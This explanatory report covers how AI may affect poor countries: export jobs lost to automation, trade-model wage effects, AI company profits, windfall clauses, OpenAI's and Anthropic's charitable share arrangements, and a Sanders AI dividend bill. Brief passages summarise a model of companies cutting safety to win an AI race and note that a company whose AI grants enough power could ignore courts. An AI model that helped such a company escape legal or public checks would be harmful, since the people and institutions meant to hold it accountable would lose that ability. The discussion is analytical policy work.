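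Matthew Yglesias argues in The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* (2026) that automation could remove the main way poor countries have grown richer. Britain began industrialising with textiles, and so did almost every country that followed. Sewing needs many workers and fairly simple machines, and even a badly paid factory job can be better than subsistence farming. Countries then moved on to more complicated products. This worked because rich countries wanted cheap labour. If robots could make socks for less, customers would buy those instead, since few people care who made their socks. Rich countries would also have less reason to admit migrant workers.

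Exports matter because customers at home are too few and too poor to support large industries, and because countries need foreign currency to buy machinery. Exporters also learn from demanding customers. Under Development, a newsletter about poverty and growth, describes an experiment in which researchers gave foreign orders to randomly chosen rug workshops in Egypt. The workshops' profits rose by 16% to 26%, and the weavers eventually made better rugs with the same looms.

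This route was already narrowing. Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024, but garment employment stayed flat. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* cites estimates that automation could eliminate up to 60% of the country's garment jobs by 2030, which would be a very sudden drop after years of flat employment. Robots can also destroy jobs in countries that do not use them. In the World Bank's *Daron Acemoglu on the Good-Jobs Imperative* (2026), Acemoglu says that small car-parts makers in Mexico lost work when American companies installed robots and brought production home.

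It is much less clear that robots will soon replace the lowest-paid manual workers. One reader asked Yglesias for evidence that a robot could sew for less than a worker in a poor country, since most AI progress has been with text and images. Yglesias accepts that full automation is uncertain, and that cheap AI might help poor countries build industries that sell to their own people.

Office work done for foreign customers is more exposed. India's largest IT firms hired about 600,000 new graduates in the 2022 financial year and about 120,000 in 2025. Call centres and back offices in the Philippines added 135,000 jobs in 2023 and 80,000 in 2025. Total employment in both industries was still growing, and some of the fall in Indian hiring followed a boom during the pandemic. But these industries can lift more people out of poverty only if they keep taking on new workers.

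Low wages may protect some of these jobs for a while. In one study, an AI assistant made the newest customer service workers 34% more productive and barely changed the output of the most skilled, so a low-paid worker with AI may compete well. But *Under Development* estimates that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 10 to 50 each year. AI can also hold down the pay of people who keep their jobs. Advertised rates for translation on the freelance site Upwork fell by more than 20% after ChatGPT appeared.

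Few extremely poor people work in call centres or garment factories. Gill told the conference at which Acemoglu spoke that about 62% of poor workers are in agriculture. The first people to lose work would therefore be somewhat better off than the poorest. The poorest would lose the chance to move into those jobs, and some would lose money that relatives in the cities send home.

### How AI could narrow the wage gap and widen the income gap

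The outlook for wages is more hopeful in a standard theory of trade, the Heckscher–Ohlin model. In this model, countries export goods that make heavy use of whatever they have in abundance. Bangladesh has many workers with little schooling and exports T-shirts, while Taiwan has many engineers and exports microchips. Because the goods compete in one world market, trade pushes pay for the same kind of work towards the same level everywhere.

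Suppose AI can do the work of educated people but not manual work. In an invented example, the rich North has 15 skilled and 10 unskilled workers, and the poor South has 10 skilled and 90 unskilled. World output depends equally on both kinds of work, so each kind earns half of world income. AI then adds the equivalent of 75 skilled workers, and the North owns all of it.

| Per person per day | Before AI | After AI |
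|---|---|---|
| Skilled wage | $40 | $20 |
| Unskilled wage | $10 | $20 |
| Average wage in the North | $28 | $20 |
| Average wage in the South | $13 | $20 |
| Average income in the North, including AI income | $28 | $80 |
| Average income in the South | $13 | $20 |

Skilled work becomes abundant, so its price falls. Unskilled workers earn more because much more skilled work, done by people or AI, now complements each worker's labor. The average wage in the South catches up with the North's. But AI brings in $1,500 a day, or $60 for each person in the North, so income per person in the North rises from about twice the South's to four times.

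If the South owned a share *s* of the AI, the ratio of Northern to Southern income would be

(20 + 60(1 − *s*)) / (20 + 15*s*)

The South would have to own 40% of the AI to stop the gap from widening, and 80%, its share of the population, to close it. Under other assumptions, the share needed to stop the gap from widening is as high as two-thirds. Poor countries own very little AI today. But the average Southerner in the example gains $7 a day without owning any AI, so AI could reduce poverty while making the world more unequal.

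The model leaves out the enormous differences between countries in pay for the same work. Skills explain only about half of the difference in countries' incomes. The model also has no growth over time, so it omits the move from farms to factories that Yglesias describes. Its result depends on which workers AI replaces. Cristian Alonso and colleagues (2022) modelled robots that replace unskilled workers, and found that poor countries fell further behind. Both results could be right at different times, with manual workers gaining while AI mainly does office work, then losing if cheap robots follow.

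### Who keeps the value of an invention?

The example also assumes that AI's owners can charge as much as a skilled worker earns. Competition would probably stop them, judging by past innovations. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). Nearly all the rest went to customers, mostly as lower prices.

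Nordhaus's figure combines two estimates. Innovators capture about 7% of the benefit at first, and that share shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy or improve on the idea. After five years, they would capture about 2.3%, and after ten years less than 1%.

Investors can badly misjudge the share of benefits that innovators keep. According to NBER, Nordhaus calculated, in an example based on the internet boom, that technology companies would gain $6 trillion in value if they kept 90% of the benefits of faster innovation. Their value rose by about that much between 1995 and 2000. If they kept only the share he estimated innovators usually keep, the gain would have been $400 billion.

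If AI raised world output by 10%, or roughly $11 trillion a year, and AI companies kept 2.2% of that, they would get about $240 billion a year. That is about four-fifths of the $304 billion a year that would nearly end extreme poverty at the old $2.15-a-day line. But Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over many industries. Drug companies with strong patents keep a much larger share, and AI companies could too if few rivals can afford to build the best models.

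### Will AI companies make extraordinary profits?

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive and investor, thinks AI companies will not keep most of the wealth that AI creates. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, Graylin (2026) compares them with Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet. Cisco was right about the internet, and its revenue kept growing after the crash of 2000, but its shares fell by more than 85% and did not regain their peak until December 2025. Graylin expects cheap Chinese models, which anyone can download, to take much of the market. Businesses that use AI would keep most of the savings at first, and competition would then push them to pass the savings on to consumers.

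Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in autumn 2026 as it prepared to list its shares, and they contain evidence for both views. Third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. Over the first nine months of the year, the company lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, and computing and infrastructure made up more than half of its spending (MarketWatch, 2026, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*).

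However, Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and Nolan reports a 15% profit margin excluding those charges and staff pay in shares. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue for each dollar spent on computing rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Investors were expected to value the company at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. At 20 times yearly profit, a $2 trillion valuation would require Anthropic to earn $100 billion a year.

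Only part of a profit that large would be a windfall. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and its investors need a return for taking that risk. The windfall would be the profit beyond that return. But early shareholders can make a windfall even if the company never does, by selling to people who expect too much, as those who sold Cisco shares in March 2000 did.

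The price cuts suggest that competition is working for now, but they do not settle the dispute. Building the best models costs so much that only a few companies may survive, and they could then raise prices. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) similarly concludes from a model that AI's effect on inequality depends on whether the technology is proprietary or a commodity, and on how much of their profits companies share with workers.

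### What cheap AI can do for a poor household

Cheap AI helps people only if they can use it or if it lowers the price of something they buy. About 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. About 13% of the region's people live outside mobile broadband range, and another 60% are within range but do not use it, according to Under Development. The cheapest internet-capable device costs the poorest fifth about 99% of a month's income. Fixed broadband costs 31% of average monthly income in low-income countries and 1% in rich ones, the Center for Global Development reports.

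AI use follows income. Singapore's share of Claude use is 4.6 times its share of the world's population, while India's is 0.27 times and Nigeria's is 0.2 times. Use of free chatbots may be spread more evenly, since many people use Claude for programming.

Researchers have already measured some of AI's benefits in Africa. In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in which pupils used a chatbot with a teacher's help, and their English improved considerably. In Kenya, Robert Korom and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with an AI tool that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, although patients did not report clearly better health. OpenAI helped run that study and has an interest in the result.

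AI advice does not help everyone. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave an AI adviser to randomly chosen small business owners in Kenya. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. AI also makes more mistakes with people unlike those in its training data. One skin-disease app was about 70% accurate on its developers' own data. When researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, its top five suggestions included the right diagnosis only 17% of the time.

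The main obstacle is often something AI cannot supply. A midwife can now use AI with an ultrasound scanner to spot a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother still needs a surgeon, blood and a hospital she can reach in time. Katya Klinova, who works on AI for development at the UN, points out that smartphones are common even in villages whose houses have dirt floors and no sanitation. She also doubts that an AI able to discover drugs would be used much on diseases of the poor, because drug companies already neglect those diseases as unprofitable.

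### When AI replaces local services

A country that uses foreign AI also has to pay for it. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, gives the example of an accounting firm that hands its work to a foreign AI agent. The firm serves more clients per hour of paid work, but part of what they pay now goes abroad. If exporters' own use of AI is left out, national income in his model is

*E* = *Y* / (*a* + *bm*)

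where *Y* is the output of industries that can export, *a* is the share of spending that goes on their kind of goods, *b* is the share that goes on local services that can use AI, and *m* is the part of those services' revenue that goes to foreign AI suppliers. With invented figures of *Y* = $100, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.3, income is $250 when nobody uses AI. If a tenth of the services' revenue goes abroad, income falls to about $233.

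People could still be better off if the services became cheap enough. In this example, their price would have to fall by just over a fifth to make up for the lost income, if other prices stayed the same. Whether it falls that far depends on how much of the saving the foreign supplier keeps. Using figures for Brazil, Levy Yeyati estimates that wider use of AI in local services reduces the country's output, after subtracting what it pays for AI, if suppliers have the bargaining power to keep more than about 15% of the saving. For exporters the limit is about 66%, because AI helps them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for it.

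These results apply when wages have already fallen as low as workers will accept, so that people who lose their jobs stop working. Nobody has measured the suppliers' actual share, so the limits can't be used to forecast what will happen. But they show how a poor country could become poorer by adopting a useful technology if the companies selling it have enough market power.

### The intelligence curse

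Oil can free a government from depending on its people's taxes. In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that AI capable of doing most jobs would similarly free governments and companies from depending on people, and called the result the "intelligence curse". A state builds schools, roads and courts partly because productive people pay more tax. A company pays good wages because its workers could otherwise leave for a rival. If AI did the work more cheaply, the state could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies, and neither the state nor employers would earn much from investing in people.

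People would also lose bargaining power. A strike does not stop production if machines do the work. Surveillance and armed drones could make a revolt easier to suppress. Drago and Laine expect this to be worse than the resource curse, because oil companies still need some workers and oil eventually runs out.

Similar incentives have produced very different results in oil countries. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had the same autocrat for decades. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's rulers to spend on their people. Drago and Laine argue that AI would weaken that threat, but they accept that a strong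 democracy can escape the curse, as Norway did with oil.

Rich democracies already make some of their largest payments to pensioners, whose work they do not need, because pensioners vote and most other people expect to become pensioners. This is good evidence that people can keep political power without being economically useful, at least while elections remain free. Acemoglu is less hopeful that redistribution could replace wages. He told the World Bank conference that Europe is more equal than the United States mainly because its wages are more equal before taxes and benefits, and that no redistribution in history has been large enough to offset the loss of most jobs.

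The intelligence curse describes an incentive that would take full effect only if AI replaced most workers. Autocracies seem most at risk. But the theory leaves out a more immediate problem for people in poor countries: their governments may have no AI income to share or steal.

### How far AI resembles oil

Nigeria's government wasted much of its oil money, but it received that money because the oil was in Nigeria. *Under Development* reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI. A poor country that hosts a data centre would earn mainly land rent and payments for electricity, while the larger profits from chips and models would go to foreign owners.

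AI could still bring some poor countries a resource windfall like oil. Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development* warns that demand for the minerals used in AI could worsen the resource curse in fragile states. Yglesias adds that if robots did the mining, whoever controlled the government could collect all the rent without paying workers, which would make a coup more tempting.

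An oil field cannot move, so a government can tax it heavily once a company has drilled the wells. A finished AI model is a computer file whose owner can move the legal rights and much of the profit to a country with lower taxes. The data centres that run it are harder to move. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) notes that countries with many AI chips have legal authority over them and can tax them, while other countries have to rent access. It proposes taxes on the use of AI, which could also raise money for the countries where the customers live.

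States own most of the world's oil, and large exporters sometimes agree to limit production to keep the price up. Private shareholders own most AI companies, which compete with one another and with free models. This competition could eliminate much of the rent before anyone taxes it. If a few companies came to dominate, they would have more to share but also more political influence to resist sharing it.

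Oil exporters can prosper even if their own citizens are too poor to buy much, because foreigners buy the oil. AI companies also sell abroad, so foreign governments can tax or restrict their sales. This gives a large market such as India some bargaining power, but a country such as Malawi has almost none, because an AI company would lose little revenue if it lost its customers there.

Oil is also easier to tax because inspectors can measure each barrel and look up its price. An AI company's profit depends on how it accounts for chips, research and payments between its branches in different countries. Measuring how much customers use a model is simpler, but a tax on use could make AI more expensive for the people the tax was meant to help, and companies would owe it even when they made no profit.

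### When is there a windfall to share?

The amount of money available to share depends mainly on whether AI companies can keep prices well above their costs. How badly poor people need that money depends mostly on whether there is still global demand for their work.

| | Demand for poor people's work holds up | Demand for poor people's work collapses |
|---|---|---|
| **Competition makes AI cheap** | Little windfall. Poor people gain from better pay and cheaper goods, if they have power and connections. | Little windfall, although the world is richer. Help would have to come from general taxes in rich countries. |
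| **A few companies keep AI expensive** | A large windfall. Sharing it would speed up progress that growth could also bring, more slowly. | A large windfall, and poor countries have few other ways to grow. Sharing matters most here. |

In the top right case, a promise to share AI profits would pay out very little, because the gains would be spread among millions of businesses and consumers, most of them in rich countries, and no single company would have a fortune to give away. Proposals for sharing AI profits fit the bottom right case best. Present evidence is closest to the top left case, since prices are falling and there is little sign yet that robots are replacing the cheapest manual labour, though either could change.

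Sharing AI wealth matters most to people whose countries own no AI, depend on exports that AI can replace, and collect little tax. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warn that automation could reverse much of what poorer countries have gained from trade over the past half-century. If AI replaces a call-centre worker in Manila, the Philippine government cannot tax the companies that profit, as the US government could if the worker were American. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial intelligence could mean technological advancement but only for a privileged few* points out that a country's own policies cannot compensate its people when the whole country loses and the winners live abroad.

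## What would a windfall clause oblige AI companies to pay, and would it hold?

AI companies could choose to share their profits even with people whose governments cannot tax those companies. A windfall clause is an AI company's binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the University of Oxford, proposed the idea and argued that the promise would cost companies little while such profits were still unlikely. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made different promises.

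### The contract and its brackets

The clause would be a contract between an AI company and a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. As a party to the contract, the distributor could sue the company if it did not pay.

What the company owes in a year depends on its profit before income tax, including the profits of its subsidiaries, as a share of gross world product, the total annual output of all countries. O’Keefe and colleagues suggest these rates as an illustration:

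| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Share of that part it must give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as with income tax. A company that earned 2% of world output would owe nothing on the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the last 1%:

0 + 0.01 × 0.9% + 0.20 × 1% = 0.209% of world output

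That is about a tenth of its profit. The payment rises smoothly, so a company never loses money by earning more.

O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits above about 1% of world output as a windfall, and they found that no company in history had earned that much. In 2018, only Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, earned enough to owe anything under the clause, even at the 1% rate. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing.

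### What companies would owe today

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would begin when a company's profit passed $120 billion. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned about $159 billion before tax in 2025, more than any other technology company. It would have owed 1% of the $39 billion above that threshold, or about $390 million.

| Yearly profit before tax | Share of world output | Payment |
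|---|---|---|
| $159 billion (Alphabet in 2025) | 0.13% | $0.4 billion |
| $300 billion | 0.25% | $1.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion |

The chipmaker Nvidia may have overtaken Alphabet in profit, though full results for 2026 are not out yet. Even a company that earned $300 billion this year would owe only 0.6% of its profit. A single company would have to earn about $2.7 trillion, roughly 17 times what Alphabet earned, to owe the $304 billion a year that would nearly end extreme poverty at the old line of $2.15 a day.

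The brackets also apply to each company separately, so the total owed depends on how the profit is divided among companies. One company earning 2.4% of world output would owe about $347 billion, while four companies earning 0.6% each would owe $24 billion in total. A clause with these rates is therefore useful mainly if one company earns almost all the profit.

Profit can also be a poor guide to who has become rich. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company might make unnecessary investments to keep its profit low, and AI companies also have good reason to spend heavily on computing power. Anthropic would owe nothing because of its losses this year, even though its early shareholders have made enormous gains.

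O'Keefe and colleagues consider two alternatives that would help with this. One is to base payments on a company's market value, which managers cannot easily push down without upsetting shareholders, but the company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. The other is to pay in shares instead of cash. For example, a company could give a charity bonds that turn into shares once the company's profits reach a certain level.

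### Can directors promise so much?

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues studied the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts give directors wide freedom to donate, provided the gift is reasonable. The courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, which was 10% of taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. In one case, they approved a museum donation that critics valued at 15% to 17% of the company's income.

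A payment under the clause could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise with the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but they were worth far less when the company granted them.

If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of owing $251 billion in ten years, and it discounts future costs by 10% a year, the promise costs it about $1 billion today. If the chance is 20%, the cost is about $19 billion, which is much harder to justify as a way of earning goodwill. The legal argument therefore gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely, so it would have been stronger for a company that signed in 2020 than for a leading company that signed now.

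O'Keefe and colleagues think companies would get something in return, such as easier recruitment and less hostility from governments. These benefits are real but hard to measure, and a company could get many of them from a vaguer promise.

### If the winner refuses to pay

John Bridge argued in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* (2022) that the law may offer no adequate remedy if a developer breaks its promise. In an ordinary dispute, a court can order a company to pay, and can have its property seized if it refuses. But a company that earned several percent of world output could afford years of litigation and might persuade legislators to change the law. If its AI gave it enough power, it could ignore the court. This is the commitment problem again, because the company would have to pay when it was most able to refuse.

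The small payments in the second bracket partly address this problem. A company that had paid $400 million one year and $1 billion the next would find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound by the contract. The distributor would also have time to set up before the payments became huge. However, a record of payment would not stop a company that no longer feared the courts from refusing to pay.

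Giving the distributor shares early would do more, because the distributor would then own part of the company and would not have to collect a debt. The company could still dilute those shares or refuse to pay dividends, but it would have to either mistreat other shareholders in the same way or openly discriminate against a charity.

The distributor must also want to enforce the contract. If the company's leaders choose who runs the distributor, the two sides can agree to change the terms, and nobody else might have the right to object. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting members of the public challenge in court how the money is managed, which would make a private deal harder.

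### Who gains from controlling the money?

*A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer Larks, argues that the clause could give company leaders more power. Suppose a founder owns 2% of a company. If it earns another $1 billion, the founder's share is $20 million. But if the company must give $200 million of that to a fund the founder runs, the founder directs ten times as much money. That could give the founder more reason to win the race to build powerful AI, even though shareholders would gain less.

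O'Keefe and colleagues found that American courts generally let managers steer company donations to their favourite charities, and have not treated a manager's seat on a charity's board as a personal benefit.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to publish its reasons for major decisions, submit to outside review and owe a legal duty to the people it serves. They also suggest electing some of those who run it, or giving international organisations a say. But they would consider letting companies influence the spending too, because companies might not sign otherwise. That would bring back much of the problem. Companies could reasonably help decide how much they pay without also choosing who receives the money.

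### Would signatories lose to their rivals?

A company that gives away a fifth of its additional profit has less to invest than a rival that keeps everything, and investors might prefer the rival. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the high rates begin only at 1% of world output, when a company would already be extraordinarily successful and could still invest vast sums. This is a good answer for a company far ahead of its rivals, but a weaker one if two companies of similar size are competing and only one has signed.

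Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. Signing would then put no company at a disadvantage, but any one company could block the agreement. The agreement would need to include Chinese companies as well as American ones. O’Keefe and colleagues note that Chinese company law encourages firms to "bear social responsibilities", but courts do not enforce that provision.

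### Could a clause make the race safer?

Bova and colleagues also asked whether a windfall clause could reduce the pressure to neglect safety. They used a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which companies race to build an AI that would transform society. Each company has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

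The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how bad a company considers a rival's victory. A company with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

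Suppose the leading company's capability is higher than the runner-up's by Δ, and everyone knows it. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will cut its safety if the first number is larger, which happens when *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The safest level the leader can choose without losing is therefore

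*s* = Δ/*e*

or 1, if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses 0.25, so there is a 75% chance of disaster.

A windfall clause makes losing less painful, because the winner gives part of the prize to causes that the losers also value. Let *τ* be the share of the prize given away, and let *d* measure how bad companies consider the donations, on the same scale as *e*. The clause multiplies enmity by

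(1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*)

The table continues the example with *d* = 0.2, which means that companies value a donated dollar at 80 cents.

| Share of the prize given away | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 70% | 72% |
| 79% | 100% |

At 79%, the expected value of the race rises from 0.25 to 0.84 for the winner and from 0.05 to 0.67 for the loser. Both gain because a smaller prize they can safely enjoy is worth more than a large one that will probably be destroyed.

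Bova and colleagues find that companies would benefit from joining a windfall clause in a wide range of cases, and more often when the AI race is more dangerous. Learning who is ahead rarely makes a company want to leave. This partly answers the worry that the leader would withdraw once it knew it was likely to win.

The example also shows that the illustrative brackets might do little for safety. A company earning 2% of world output would give away about 10% of its profit, which raises the chance of avoiding disaster only from 25% to 27%. A clause large enough to change companies' behaviour would probably have to take most of the winnings, and far fewer companies would sign it.

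In their model, Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner pays, though they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They argue that companies have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit, but that incentive doesn't guarantee they will find one. The model also assumes that companies understand the danger, care about the causes that receive the money, and would all suffer equally in a disaster. A company that thinks its own AI is safe would see much less reason to join.

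### OpenAI's cap and its foundation

OpenAI's experience shows what can happen to such a promise before any windfall arrives. It began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a company that could raise money from investors. The first investors could earn no more than 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. O'Keefe and colleagues described this cap as a possible model for a windfall clause.

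The cap lasted six years. OpenAI needed far more money than it had expected, and new investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, made much of its investment conditional on OpenAI restructuring by the end of 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI removed the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

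Suppose, using an invented figure, that the cap would have limited investors to $1 trillion in total. If the company earned $800 billion, the Foundation would have received nothing under the cap, but a 26% stake gives it $208 billion. If the company earned $5 trillion, the Foundation would have received $4 trillion under the cap, but the stake gives it $1.3 trillion. The Foundation therefore does better with the stake if OpenAI is merely very successful, but worse in the extreme case that the cap was meant for.

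In its first large round of grants, in December 2025, the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits. It has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI, but has not set a deadline. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year.

By then a new funding round had raised the value of its stake to more than $180 billion. As a benchmark, US law requires most private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year. At that rate, the stake would pay $9 billion a year, or 3% of the $304 billion needed to nearly end extreme poverty. The planned $1 billion is about 0.6% of the stake. Shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell quickly, so a slow start is understandable, but the size of the stake is a poor guide to how much money will reach anyone soon.

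### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its own arrangement on 18 October 2026, a month before it listed its shares. The announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committed 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations", such as workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic promised that the fund will not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

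Three days later the company had still not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic's final prospectus, filed on 19 November, records that the company had already transferred 846,840,960 shares to the fund, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026). The shares, worth about $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83, carry no votes, but the fund can sell them or give them away.

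The first additional 2% becomes possible when the share price passes $124.50, and each later milestone is 50% higher than the last. The price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days and average above it over the ten trading days before the transfer. Even then, the board decides each time whether to add anything.

The table shows what the fund could pay if the board always added the full 2% and the fund spent 5% of its value a year. It assumes that the number of shares stays the same and that the fund has sold none of its own.

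| Share price | Fund's share of the company | Value of the fund | 5% a year | As a share of $304 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 | 5% | $70 billion | $3.5 billion | 1.2% |
| $124.50 | 7% | $148 billion | $7.4 billion | 2.4% |
| $186.75 | 9% | $285 billion | $14.2 billion | 4.7% |
| $280.13 | 11% | $522 billion | $26.1 billion | 8.6% |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November. At that price, 5% of the fund would be nearly $3.8 billion a year. That is a large sum for a charity and would more than cover several of the programmes that have worked for millions of people. But to pay out $304 billion a year at 5%, a fund would need about $6.1 trillion, over four times Anthropic's total value at the offer price.

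The fund's clear advantage over a windfall clause is that it already holds shares and can pay out before Anthropic earns a profit. Its share of the company can also grow with success, much as payments under the clause would. But the clause would make those larger payments compulsory, while under the fund Anthropic's board can decline to make them.

According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), Anthropic puts the total dedicated to the public good at about 20% of its shares, but only a quarter of that is the new fund. The rest is donations its founders and employees have pledged, plus the shares the company adds to match employees' gifts. At the offer price, 20% of the company would be worth about $280 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would come to $14 billion.

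The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding, 日本時事新聞 reports. The founders may well keep their pledges, but investors and charities cannot rely on that. The employee scheme, in which about half of employees take part, is more dependable because the company has already issued about 59 million matching shares this year.

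### Who can enforce these promises?

A promise to give away AI wealth is worth most to poor people if someone outside the company can enforce it and the company's leaders do not choose who benefits. No current arrangement fully meets both conditions.

| Promise | Who can enforce it | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The distributor, in court | The distributor, under rules the parties agree |
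| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | The nonprofit and state attorneys general | The nonprofit's board |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake | The Foundation and state attorneys general | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic's fund | Mainly Anthropic's own board | The board, and later four managers |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Nobody | Each founder |

The OpenAI Foundation is a separate charity, so the law requires it to use its assets for charitable purposes, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can take it to court. They questioned the restructuring in 2025 and obtained conditions, mostly on safety and the Foundation's control of the company, but they did not save the cap. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of those who should press the company to pay also help run it.

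Anthropic's fund is less independent because it is a wholly owned subsidiary. Anthropic's board could probably change the fund's purpose or take the shares back, unless the fund's future rules prevent it. The board also decides where the money goes until it approves those rules. Four managers will then take over: the chief executive Dario Amodei, the president Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on health care in poorer countries, and knows the problems of the poor far better than most technology executives. But the other three co-founded Anthropic, which is the concentration of control that Larks warned about.

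The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, provides some check on the board by electing four of its seven directors. However, Shah chairs the trust, so he would help choose most of the directors as well as manage the fund. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the founders control the election of the other three directors and, together with employees, can overrule the trust.

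Delaware law also lets large stockholders sue if directors ignore a public benefit corporation's stated purpose. But stockholders are unlikely to sue a company for giving away too little, and the people who might receive the money have no right to sue.

Anthropic could fix much of this by moving the shares to an independent charity with a fixed payout rate, a majority of outside directors and published rules for choosing recipients. It would lose flexibility, which it says is why it chose its present structure. A law requiring companies to hand over shares would not depend on their goodwill, though a later legislature could repeal it.

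A properly drafted windfall clause would be the easiest of these promises to enforce, at least while courts still had power over the company that signed it. But the illustrative rates would collect almost nothing at today's profits, while the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund already hold shares worth some $250 billion together. Ugandan parents could complain about missing school grants only after they learned that their schools were owed the money. Neither fund has promised any particular amount to people in extreme poverty, so neither owes them anything yet.

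## Who would gain from the AI dividends proposed by governments and politicians?

A government can take a share of AI wealth by law instead of waiting for companies to offer one. The largest such proposal, from the US senator Bernie Sanders, would pay out about $350 billion a year, more than the estimated cost of nearly ending extreme poverty as measured by the old line of $2.15 a day. All of it would go to people in the United States, and the smaller American plans also leave out the rest of the world.

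### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. According to its official summary, every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales would owe a one-time tax of half its stock 90 days after the bill became law. A company that reached $200 million later would owe the tax then. The tax would cover data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics. The threshold is low for a leading AI company, since Anthropic took in nearly $200 million every day in the third quarter of 2026.

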